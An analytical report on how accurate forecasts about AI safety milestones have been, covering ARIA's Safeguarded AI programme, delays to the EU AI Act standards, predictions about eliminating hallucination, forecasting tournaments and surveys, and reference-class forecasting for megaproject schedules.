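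The main reason was a change of aim, which followed from a bad forecast about capabilities. Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do much of what the specialised team was supposed to develop. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant, which the April call had warned might happen. Recruitment may therefore have been a problem too, although Dalrymple attributed his doubts to the falling value of the work, not to the quality of the applicants.

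ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, so lack of money did not cause the first cancellation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page reports that the agency later cancelled the planned second phase of applications in physical systems as well. ARIA had assumed that companies might keep dangerous AI models off the open market, and it concluded that this assumption was wrong. Dalrymple then became an adviser, and his colleague Nora Ammann took over. The first cancellation came before her appointment, so the change of leadership did not cause it.

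Ammann gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the rewritten thesis of May 2026. The programme originally planned to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely agreement has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its end date remained the end of 2027.

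The new aim is easier in one respect, because a program's code can be described exactly, while a model of a power grid may leave out something important. Ammann also cites a precedent, an earlier DARPA programme in which formally verified software, including software on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. ARIA hopes AI will make formal verification possible for much larger systems, which would still be a considerable achievement.

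But producing secure software by December 2027 would not show that a gatekeeper can guarantee the safety of an AI running a supply chain. The 2024 goal should therefore count as largely withdrawn, even if the programme meets its new goals. The first cybersecurity call stayed open until 1 July 2026, and ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it will announce the chosen teams "in the coming months", so they will have less than 18 months before the programme is due to end.

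### The same language, dated twice

Dalrymple had published dates for his plan before he had a budget. In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie explained an earlier version of the plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* and included a roadmap "where things play out as fast as possible". Early research projects were planned for the third quarter of 2023 and the first projects with companies for the fourth. In late 2024 or 2025, or in 2028 at the latest, AI companies would formally agree to increase their investment. An international consortium would be in place by 2029.

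One of the early projects was to develop the theory of a "meta-ontology", a common mathematical language for combining very different models, such as one of an epidemic and one of an electricity grid. The 2023 roadmap allowed about five months for this. In May 2026, more than 36 months later, Ammann was still describing it as the aim of the programme's theory work, so its slip ratio was over six. ARIA's April 2025 schedule, published two years after the roadmap, allowed about 18 months for a full specification of the language. The forecast for the remaining work was therefore more than three times as long as the original forecast.

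Unless the specification ends up years late, the shorter forecast was much worse than the longer one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if forecasts were more optimistic at longer horizons. This comparison deserves little weight, because the 2023 dates were explicitly a best case and a theory that satisfies a few researchers is a smaller achievement than a specification that programmers can build from. It does show that a near date can be badly wrong when nobody has yet tried the work.

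The most distant date, for the consortium, could still be met. That looks unlikely because Ammann doubts that international agreement will come in time, but the reasons are political and have little to do with the mathematics.

### European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. The law describes these requirements in general terms, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what would satisfy the law, for example when testing a system's accuracy or managing its risks.

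On 22 May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for its planned AI Act by 30 April 2025. The Act, which took effect in August 2024, was to apply most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. Companies would therefore have had 15 months to prepare.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their first date. In April 2025 Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired their joint committee on AI, said the work would run into 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, after the rules were supposed to apply.

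In November 2025 the Commission responded to the delay by proposing to postpone the high-risk rules until standards or similar support were ready. The rules would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover. If the rules started on those dates, a 20-month delay in the standards would delay them by 16 months for uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months for AI built into products, where they were not due to apply until August 2027.

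Two of the forecasts are precise enough to compare. The Commission's original deadline was 23 months away when it was set, and the target set in October 2025 was about 14 months away, if it refers to the end of 2026.

| If the standards are finished | Slip ratio, May 2023 forecast | Slip ratio, October 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| End of June 2027 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

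In both cases the longer forecast is more optimistic, which fits the strong form of horizon-dependent optimism, but this result was almost guaranteed. By October 2025 the committee knew that the first date was wrong and had been drafting for more than two years. The later forecast could have the higher ratio only if the standards took until about the middle of 2029. The Commission also chose the first date to suit its legislation, while the people doing the work chose the second.

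The delays were mostly due to staffing and procedure. Experts whose main jobs are elsewhere write the drafts, and national standards bodies then have to agree on them. One of the October measures allowed a standard to be published after a successful public consultation and vote, without a second formal vote. The committee also had to start before the law was final, because the Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act took effect. Part of the difficulty was technical, because existing international standards dealt mainly with risks to an organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

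A standard is a document, so these were output milestones, the kind Anthropic usually delivered within days of its target. The difference may be due to the number of people who have to agree. Anthropic could approve its own reports, while the European committee needed the consent of dozens of national delegations with different interests. Forecasts for safety rules that depend on such agreement may need a larger correction than forecasts for a company's own reports, even at the same horizon.

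## How accurate have executives' predictions, tournaments and surveys been about safety problems?

Some forecasts about AI safety are not part of a project, such as executives' answers to audience questions and predictions by forecasters competing for a prize. Among those whose dates have passed, the clearest are about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence.

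### Two years to fix hallucination

In June 2023, Sam Altman predicted that OpenAI would get the problem of AI making things up to "a much, much better place" (O'Brien 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt*). He thought this would take "a year and a half, two years", or until some time between December 2024 and June 2025, and that people would no longer be talking about the problem by then. He was answering a question from the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler at a campus event in New Delhi. Bagler used AI to invent recipes, and one made-up ingredient could ruin a dish.

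In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, went further. He said that "we're going to largely eliminate hallucinations entirely", probably within two years, or by October 2025, according to a transcript from the Economic Club of New York (2023). "Largely" and "entirely" contradict each other, so it is fairer to read this as a prediction that most hallucinations would be eliminated.

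Others gave shorter horizons. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), the AI critic Gary Marcus says that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet that hallucinations would go away within three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reports that a former Google researcher predicted in April 2024 that the problem would be "solvable" within a year. This was a weaker claim than Suleyman's, because a problem can be solvable well before anyone solves it.

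The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien that the problem wasn't fixable, because language models only produce likely strings of words and are only right by chance. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, expected models to keep making mistakes at some rate.

Altman and Suleyman were both still talking about hallucination when the dates they had predicted came. In mid-2025 Altman found it interesting that people trusted ChatGPT so much, "because AI hallucinates", as quoted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes shocking claims, asks users not to trust* (2025). Suleyman, by then running Microsoft's AI division, expected enormous progress in 2025 but called hallucination "still a critical blocker" to AI adoption in *Agents of action*. He had also begun to tie reliability to new models instead of a date. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI* reports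 his view that consistent performance would take two more generations of models and up to 100 times as much computing power.

### What a hallucination rate measures

Whether the problem has been fixed depends on the measure. The firm Artificial Analysis runs one of the most widely quoted tests, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no internet access and is told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

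The hallucination rate is

*i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number that are partly correct and *a* the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers do not appear in the formula. The rate is therefore the share of questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, out of those it failed to get right. It shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, which is different from how often its answers are false.

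A model with a lower hallucination rate can still be wrong more often when it answers. The rate is the share of questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 86%, so it was wrong on about 37% of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, got 16% right and had a rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22%. Haiku guessed much less, but when it answered, it was wrong more than half the time, compared with about 40% for GPT-5.5.

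A model that can answer few questions can also easily get a low rate by declining the rest. The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were hard for leading models, so rates in everyday use are likely to differ.

With those cautions, the table shows how three leading developers have done.

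| Developer | November 2025 | April 2026 | October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 81% | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus: about 49% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |

The figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Artificial Analysis (2025), and the three for April come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The figure for Claude 4.1 Opus is calculated from its other scores. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra dates from the model's release, which Artificial Analysis covered in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last column is not strictly comparable with the others because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and added new ones.

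Google's rate fell steeply within a year. OpenAI's fell much less, and Anthropic's went down and then back up. Bender's view that the problem can't be fixed looks too strong if a leading developer can get a model to decline almost every question it would get wrong. But in October 2025, when Suleyman's two-year forecast period ended, leading models still guessed on most of the hard questions they couldn't answer.

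OpenAI's own figures look much better. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours it changed these to 2% and 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), and it kept adjusting them. OpenAI said the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Either pair shows a large improvement over one generation, but figures that change this much within hours are a poor basis for deciding when a milestone was reached.

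### How late the predictions were

OpenAI's figure of 2% or 4.2% counts as largely eliminating hallucination on a lenient reading, so the milestone was reached in September 2026. The forecasts are still unresolved on a strict reading, which would require all the leading models to stop guessing.

| Forecast | Made | Months ahead | Slip ratio if reached in September 2026 | Slip ratio if still open |
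|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, as Marcus recalls it | 2023 | 3 | Over 10 | Over 11 |
| Former Google researcher | April 2024 | 12 | 2.4 | Over 2.6 |
| Altman | June 2023 | 18 to 24 | 1.6 to 2.2 | Over 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Suleyman | October 2023 | 24 | 1.5 | Over 1.6 |

All four were too early on both readings. Altman's prediction is the easiest to defend, because "a much, much better place" is vague enough that some improvement in 2025 might have satisfied him. But he also predicted that the subject would stop coming up, and he was still raising it himself.

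The shortest forecast looks by far the worst and the longest looks best because of how the ratio is calculated, not because optimism shrinks with the horizon. All four people were forecasting the same event and spoke within about a year of each other, so the actual time was nearly the same for all of them, and dividing it by a shorter forecast gives a larger ratio. A set of forecasts like this will always produce a slope β close to zero, whatever the forecasters' habits. It can show that people were too optimistic about hallucination, but not whether longer horizons made them more optimistic.

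### Why better models kept guessing

Suleyman was optimistic because each generation of models used about ten times as much computing power as the one before, and he expected larger models to become so controllable that they would have few unintended biases. Computing power did grow as he expected, but this did not automatically make models decline questions they couldn't answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how often it hallucinated. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on their overall index, mostly because it gave more correct answers, while its tendency to guess fell only modestly.

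Part of the explanation is that developers were rewarding guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model can only gain by guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, a model with probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points for answering, so it should answer only when *q* is above one half. Jackson and colleagues use this second rule for their overall index. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that the first stage of training would lead to errors even if every document in the training data were true.

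Forecasters who extrapolate from rising test scores will expect a safety problem to fade as models improve, but this works only if the scores reward the behaviour in question. Progress can be fast once developers start measuring and rewarding that behaviour, as Google's rates suggest, but it may be harder to predict when they will start.

### What traders thought

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, had no product to sell and were less optimistic than Altman or Suleyman. In the market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, they put the chance at about a third at one point and at 8% by November 2025.

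Even if traders were right at first, the price should have fallen as the deadline approached without a solution. Suppose a chance of one in three was correct with two years left, and a solution was equally likely to arrive in any month. With two months left and still no solution, the chance should have dropped to about 3%. Traders still put it at 8%.

Traders may have been predicting how the market would be judged as much as how the technology would improve. The market's creator wrote that he would resolve it as "no" if he could copy an expert's trick prompt and get a hallucination himself. A commenter on the same page proposed counting a 95% reduction as a solution. A model could easily meet the commenter's standard but fail the creator's. One trader predicted that even if models were right 99% of the time, Marcus would still find an example to complain about. A later and very thinly traded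 market, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, put the chance that pure language models will still hallucinate in 2029 at 67%.

Prediction markets on alignment itself are harder to settle because no public test for it exists. The market on OpenAI's four-year plan stood at 15% when Leike discussed it in 2023, and someone will have to judge the outcome when the market closes in July 2027.

### A tournament with four deadlines

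Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, avoided this difficulty by asking about test scores. In August 2021 his group paid the forecasting platform Hypermind to run a contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best published result on four tests as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check how far off they were and how unlikely they had thought the actual result was.

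Three of the tests measured ability: competition mathematics, multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, and recognising actions in short videos. The fourth measured robustness, using small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries, that an attacker had altered to fool the model. The attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to mistake the object. DARPA's GARD programme was trying to remove the same kind of weakness.

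Steinhardt published the first year's results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress was faster than forecasters expected on all three tests of ability, and the results for mathematics and exams fell outside their 90% ranges. Progress on robustness was slower than expected, and the record had hardly moved in a year. Steinhardt found it worrying that abilities were improving quickly while a safety property was not.

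These scores can be turned into times. Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues first passed 70.4% on the altered photographs in February 2023, reaching 70.7% by training on large numbers of artificially generated images. That was about 18 months after the forecast was made, and the forecast was for 10 to 11 months, so the slip ratio is 1.7. In mathematics, the forecasters had not expected models to get half the problems right until 2025. Google's Minerva got half right by the first deadline, for a slip ratio of about 0.2.

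The two ratios have different horizons, so comparing them directly can't establish whether optimism grows with the horizon. But the same people, forecasting on the same day with the same prize money, were too optimistic about robustness and too pessimistic about mathematics. Commercial interest is the obvious explanation for what Altman and Suleyman said, but it can't explain these errors, because the forecasters had no company to promote.

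One robustness test is weak evidence, though. Fewer people were working on altered photographs than on language models, and the forecast missed by less than four points, which was within the forecasters' stated range. The test is also very different from the problems that concern most safety researchers today. A contest that asked about ten safety measures at four horizons would be much more informative and would cost little.

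### What surveys ask about safety

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their questions about safety were mostly about how hard and how valuable the alignment problem was, and whether society should give safety research higher priority. They did not ask when anyone would solve the problem.

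One question came close, asking whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of respondents thought this more likely than not. Amodei's goal for 2027, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems, is a different milestone, but the researchers were plainly less hopeful about interpretability than he was. The question has a horizon of about five years, and people can score the answers in 2028 if they agree on what counts as knowing the true reasons.

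In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of AI experts who regularly answer new forecasting questions. The first round covered subjects such as mathematics, AI's use at work, electricity and self-driving cars, but included no question about when a safety problem would be solved.

The surveys have a lot of information about when researchers expect dangerous capabilities, but almost none about when they expect protection against them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that too few forecasts have come due, even for capabilities. Even fewer forecasts about safety have come due.

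### Asking for a year or a probability

If a survey did ask when a safety problem would be solved, the answer would depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the years by which advanced AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and asked others for the chance that it would arrive by certain years. People asked the second way put advanced AI later, although both forms should in principle reveal the same beliefs. Sarma and colleagues report that effects of this kind can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

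The 2023 survey's forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 24 years after the survey. Question wording alone could change that wait by about half. A small change of subject can make an even larger difference. The same survey's median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although a machine that does every task better than a person could presumably do every job. One reason for the gap is that automation also requires employers to adopt the machines.

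Another problem is that people usually ask when something will happen without mentioning a probability. Consider a researcher who thinks a problem is equally likely to take more or less than ten years. Like most research, it might take much longer than that, but it can't take less than zero time. Suppose the natural logarithm of the time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.8. The researcher could then honestly answer "When will this be solved?" with the single most likely time, about 5 years, the midpoint, 10 years, or the average, nearly 14 years.

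If she names the most likely date, she will miss it 79% of the time, and the typical slip ratio will be 1.9, even though her beliefs are exactly right. That ratio is *e*^(σ²), so it depends only on how uncertain she is. For a nearer problem with a σ of 0.4, it would be 1.17. People tend to be less certain about distant problems, so someone who always names the most likely date would show the strong form of horizon-dependent optimism without any error of judgement. Altman could have been naming the most likely date when he said "a year and a half, two years".

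Asking for a probability by a fixed date avoids this. It also lets the researcher admit that a problem may never be solved, which they can't do by naming a single year.

### Judgements without dates

Many of the people who know most about alignment don't predict when it will be solved. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in November 2025 that alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem. He thought current models were fairly well aligned, but that the most difficult parts, such as supervising systems more capable than people, had not yet arrived. His view may well be right, but it is consistent with a solution in either 2028 or 2050, so it can't be scored as too early or too late.

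Roger Dearnaley, another alignment researcher, comes closer to a forecast. He guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done and doubts that it will be finished before superintelligence arrives. He estimates that the work so far has taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, and compares this with about 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and more than three million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings.

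If the share done means the share of total effort, the whole job would take between 18,000 person-years (if 3,600 is 20% of it) and 270,000 (if 27,000 is 10%). That fifteenfold range doesn't include uncertainty about how fast the field will grow or how much of the work AI will do. Dearnaley offers these as rough estimates, and they are useful for deciding how much to spend. They can't be scored for accuracy, because no observation in any particular year would show that the job had been only 15% done in 2026.

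Declining to name a date may be good judgement, but if careful researchers decline while confident executives give dates, the dated forecasts will be more optimistic than the field as a whole.

### Capability forecasts used to be too early

Forecasters have recently expected AI capabilities to arrive much later than they did. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030, so the slip ratios are about 0.2 and 0.4.

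Researchers' longer forecasts have moved in the same direction. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues found similar shifts in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. People don't usually revise forecasts this much unless something has surprised them, though a revision doesn't by itself mean the earlier forecast failed.

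By contrast, some pioneers of AI were much too optimistic, according to Muehlhauser (2016), which went back to the original sources for many early predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the prediction, which gives a slip ratio of 4. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine more intelligent than any person would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

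A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said longer. No such system existed 50 years later, so the majority who had expected one by then were too early.

Muehlhauser also warns that the best-known failures are often exaggerated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article had other errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. The account of Hoffman's three-month bet on hallucination comes from an opponent's memory, so it deserves the same caution.

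The history makes it harder to believe that people are naturally too pessimistic about capability or too optimistic about safety. Opinion on capability seems to have lagged behind events in both periods. Early successes led researchers to expect more of the same, and decades of disappointment then made them cautious just before progress sped up. If that is the pattern, safety problems could eventually be solved sooner than forecast, for instance if AI agents begin to do most of the research.

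### Do safety forecasts now err the other way?

The limited evidence so far suggests that safety forecasts set dates that are too early. Forecasters overestimated robustness in 2022, and everyone on record with a date for fixing hallucination was too early. However, Anthropic finished its automated search for jailbreaks almost three months ahead of schedule, and most researchers in the 2023 survey doubted that people would understand AI systems' reasons by 2028.

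Optimism seems to depend on who makes the forecast. Executives speaking in public were the most optimistic, Manifold's traders were less so, and surveyed researchers were, if anything, pessimistic. The comparison is loose because these groups answered different questions, but a funder who hears a date from a chief executive has good reason to seek a forecast from a disinterested panel too.

The two kinds of error also add up. Suppose a government expects a dangerous capability in four years and a safeguard against it in three, which leaves a year to spare. If the capability takes half as long as forecast and the safeguard takes 50% longer, the capability arrives after two years and the safeguard after four and a half, leaving a gap of two and a half years. Neither error would be unusual among the forecasts described here.

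## How are megaproject schedules corrected, and does the correction work?

Governments have long records of late and over-budget railways, roads and dams, and some now use those records to correct the estimates for new projects. Users of this method, called reference-class forecasting, assume that a new plan is wrong by about as much as similar plans were, and they add time or money to match without looking for the plan's specific mistakes.

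### From the outside view to an uplift

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky proposed countering the planning fallacy with an outside view, which bases a forecast on how similar projects turned out. An inside view builds the forecast from the details of the project itself. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on megaprojects (usually defined as projects costing at least $1 billion), describes a team that included Kahneman and expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had done. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as short as everyone else's. The team took eight years, so its slip ratio (actual time divided by forecast time) was between 3.2 and 5.3.

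Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure, which he sets out in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The planner chooses a reference class of completed projects similar to the new one and calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its estimate. The planner then decides what chance of an overrun is acceptable and finds the uplift, the percentage that, added to the original estimates, would have prevented overruns in the corresponding share of past projects.

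Flyvbjerg first put the procedure into practice in the British Department for Transport's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). If the department would accept a 50% chance of going over budget, it had to add 15% to the cost of a road and 40% to the cost of a railway. If it would accept only a 10% chance, it had to add 45% for a road and 68% for a railway.

### A worked example

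In this invented example, a project is due to start on 1 January 2027 and take 48 months. The planner finds ten similar projects, with schedule overruns of −10%, 0%, 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 100% and 180%. Five of the ten overran by 20% or less, and eight by 60% or less.

| Date | Past projects that would have met it | Uplift | Months allowed | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3 of 10 | None | 48 | 1 January 2031 |
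| 50% chance | 5 of 10 | 20% | 57.6 | October 2031 |
| 80% chance | 8 of 10 | 60% | 76.8 | May 2033 |

With only ten projects, the 80% date depends heavily on a single project. If the eighth project had overrun by 90% instead of 60%, that date would be more than 14 months later. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote for the Department for Transport, treats 20 to 30 past projects as enough and fewer than 20 as too few.

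The planner must also remove any spare time from the estimate before applying the uplift. If the 48 months included a six-month reserve, the 50% date would fall at about 50 months (42 × 1.2) instead of 57.6.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a longer version for planners who think their project is better or worse than the average. The planner guesses the overrun, then moves the guess back towards the class average according to how reliable such guesses have been:

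corrected overrun = *m* + *r*(*g* − *m*)

Here *m* is the class average, *g* is the guess and *r* is the correlation between past guesses and outcomes. The average overrun in the example is 43.5%. If the planner guesses 10% and *r* is 0.3, the corrected overrun is about 33%, which gives a schedule of 64 months. If past guesses have not predicted outcomes, *r* is 0 and the planner should ignore the guess.

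Many planners adjust without such a formula. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjustments can bring back the original bias and recommends them only when there is strong evidence that the project differs from past ones.

### How far projects overrun

Oxford Global Projects has some of the largest samples, which include Flyvbjerg's database. It compares outcomes with the estimate in the full business case, the document a government uses to make its final decision to build. The estimate excludes contingency, and the schedule runs from that decision to opening day.

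| Project type | Schedules in sample | Median schedule overrun | 80% of schedules overran by at most | Costs in sample | Median cost overrun | 80% of costs overran by at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% | 117 | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% | 149 | 13% | 84% |
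| IT | 1,318 | 0% | 58% | 5,303 | 0% | 50% |

Megaprojects typically overrun their schedules by less than their reputation suggests, but a large minority run very late. Half of the IT projects finished on time or early, while a fifth took at least 58% longer than planned. An IT schedule therefore needs almost no correction to have an even chance of being met, but it has to be extended by about 58% to have an 80% chance.

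Other kinds of project have larger overruns. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 studies by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, cites average schedule overruns of 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power, and an average cost overrun of 157% for the Olympic Games. These averages come from separate studies, which may use different baselines, and a few extreme overruns can raise an average far above the median.

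### Do longer projects overrun by more?

Oxford Global Projects compared cost overruns on transport projects by planned length, which avoids the error of sorting projects by how long they actually took. Projects planned to take three years went over budget by about 13%, five-year projects by 20% and ten-year projects by 30%. If schedules behaved the same way, the slope β (which is above 1 when slip ratios rise with the horizon) would be about 1.12, a mild case of the strong form of horizon-dependent optimism.

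But the trend was no longer statistically significant once the analysts allowed for the type of project. Long schedules are probably associated with large overruns mostly because the types of project that overrun the most also tend to take longer. Oxford Global Projects therefore advised against separate uplifts for long projects. It also found no relationship between overruns and budget size.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that length has no effect, and a test of costs is only indirect evidence about dates. Even if the same percentage uplift is right for long and short schedules, longer schedules still have longer delays in months, which is the weak form of the claim that forecasts are more optimistic at longer horizons.

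### Why early estimates get larger uplifts

British government departments prepare a strategic outline case when they first propose a project, an outline business case when they have chosen an option, and a full business case before they sign the main contracts. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, part of the Green Book guidance, applies its largest standard uplifts to estimates in the outline business case. These uplifts are based on a 2002 study of past projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The Treasury warns that earlier estimates may need larger uplifts.

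These uplifts for the duration of building work range from 4% for ordinary buildings to 54% for equipment and software development. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital is expected to take 28 months to build. Adding the 39% uplift for unusual buildings raises the estimate to 38.9 months. If the planners then hire an experienced contractor, reuse a proven design and investigate the site, they can reduce the uplift to about 30%, or 36.3 months. They should aim to reduce it to 2%, or 28.6 months, by the time they sign the contract.

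The plan is 28 months long throughout, so the uplift falls because the design is more mature and the planners have dealt with some of the risks. In the Treasury's breakdown for unusual buildings, an inadequate business case is the largest cause of delay, at 22%. A project's first estimate usually has both the longest horizon and the roughest design, so a planner who looked only at the dates could mistake the effect of a rough design for the effect of a long horizon.

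The figures from Oxford Global Projects show what early estimates do to the overrun. These are the uplifts for rail:

| Stage of the estimate | Schedule, 50% chance | Schedule, 80% chance | Cost, 50% chance | Cost, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline case | 20% | 73% | 19% | 121% |
| Outline business case | 20% | 78% | 19% | 77% |
| Full business case | 20% | 61% | 19% | 60% |

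The typical overrun is the same at every stage, but the worst overruns are larger when the estimate is made earlier. Oxford Global Projects explains that most projects never change much in scope, and that planners tend to stick close to their first estimate. A few projects change completely, and an early estimate is made before any of those changes. An immature design therefore makes a forecast less certain without making the typical forecast more optimistic. Schedule forecasts are no more uncertain at the first stage than at the second.

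I would not put much weight on the exact numbers. For all four project types (rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings), the 80% cost uplift is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the outline stage than at the full business case, and 61 points higher at the strategic stage. Four separate sets of projects are very unlikely to produce identical differences, so the analysts probably estimated one effect for each stage and added it to every type. The unchanging medians may reflect a similar simplification.

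The Treasury's hope of reaching 2% by contract award also looks optimistic. In the 2020 data, buildings overran their schedules by 32% on average after the full business case, although the median was 5%. Even so, the generic values remain in use. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells departments to measure their own past errors and use the generic values only if they have no such evidence. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), published in June, still takes its 66% cost uplift for unusual civil engineering from the older guidance.

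### Tests against later outcomes

The most direct test comes from Britain, which made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large transport projects approved after that date and completed before 2019. Their costs exceeded the approved budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% in Mott MacDonald's sample of 50 earlier public projects. The government had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did. In the United States, which relied on computer simulations of risk instead, the target was a 70% chance, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

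The drop from 38% to 5% probably overstates the benefit. The earlier sample included projects outside transport, and the Treasury says its averages for conventionally funded projects were measured at the outline stage, whereas Park counted from construction approval. Park also left out cancelled and unfinished projects. Some of the improvement comes simply from adding the uplift, because a larger budget is easier to meet.

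The share of projects within budget is better evidence, because an accurate 50% budget should be enough for about half of projects. Of the 39 British projects, 62% came within budget, which is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 75%, so the budgets were about right or slightly generous. But the method did not make individual projects predictable. British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, and varied more than the American ones.

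Similarly, the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that the costs of British rail projects rose by only 7% on average between stages once the estimates included uplifts and contingency.

All of this evidence is about costs. Park notes that the Treasury requires reference-class forecasting for costs, duration and benefits, but the Department for Transport applies it only to costs. The method's best-known success therefore doesn't show that it can correct schedule forecasts.

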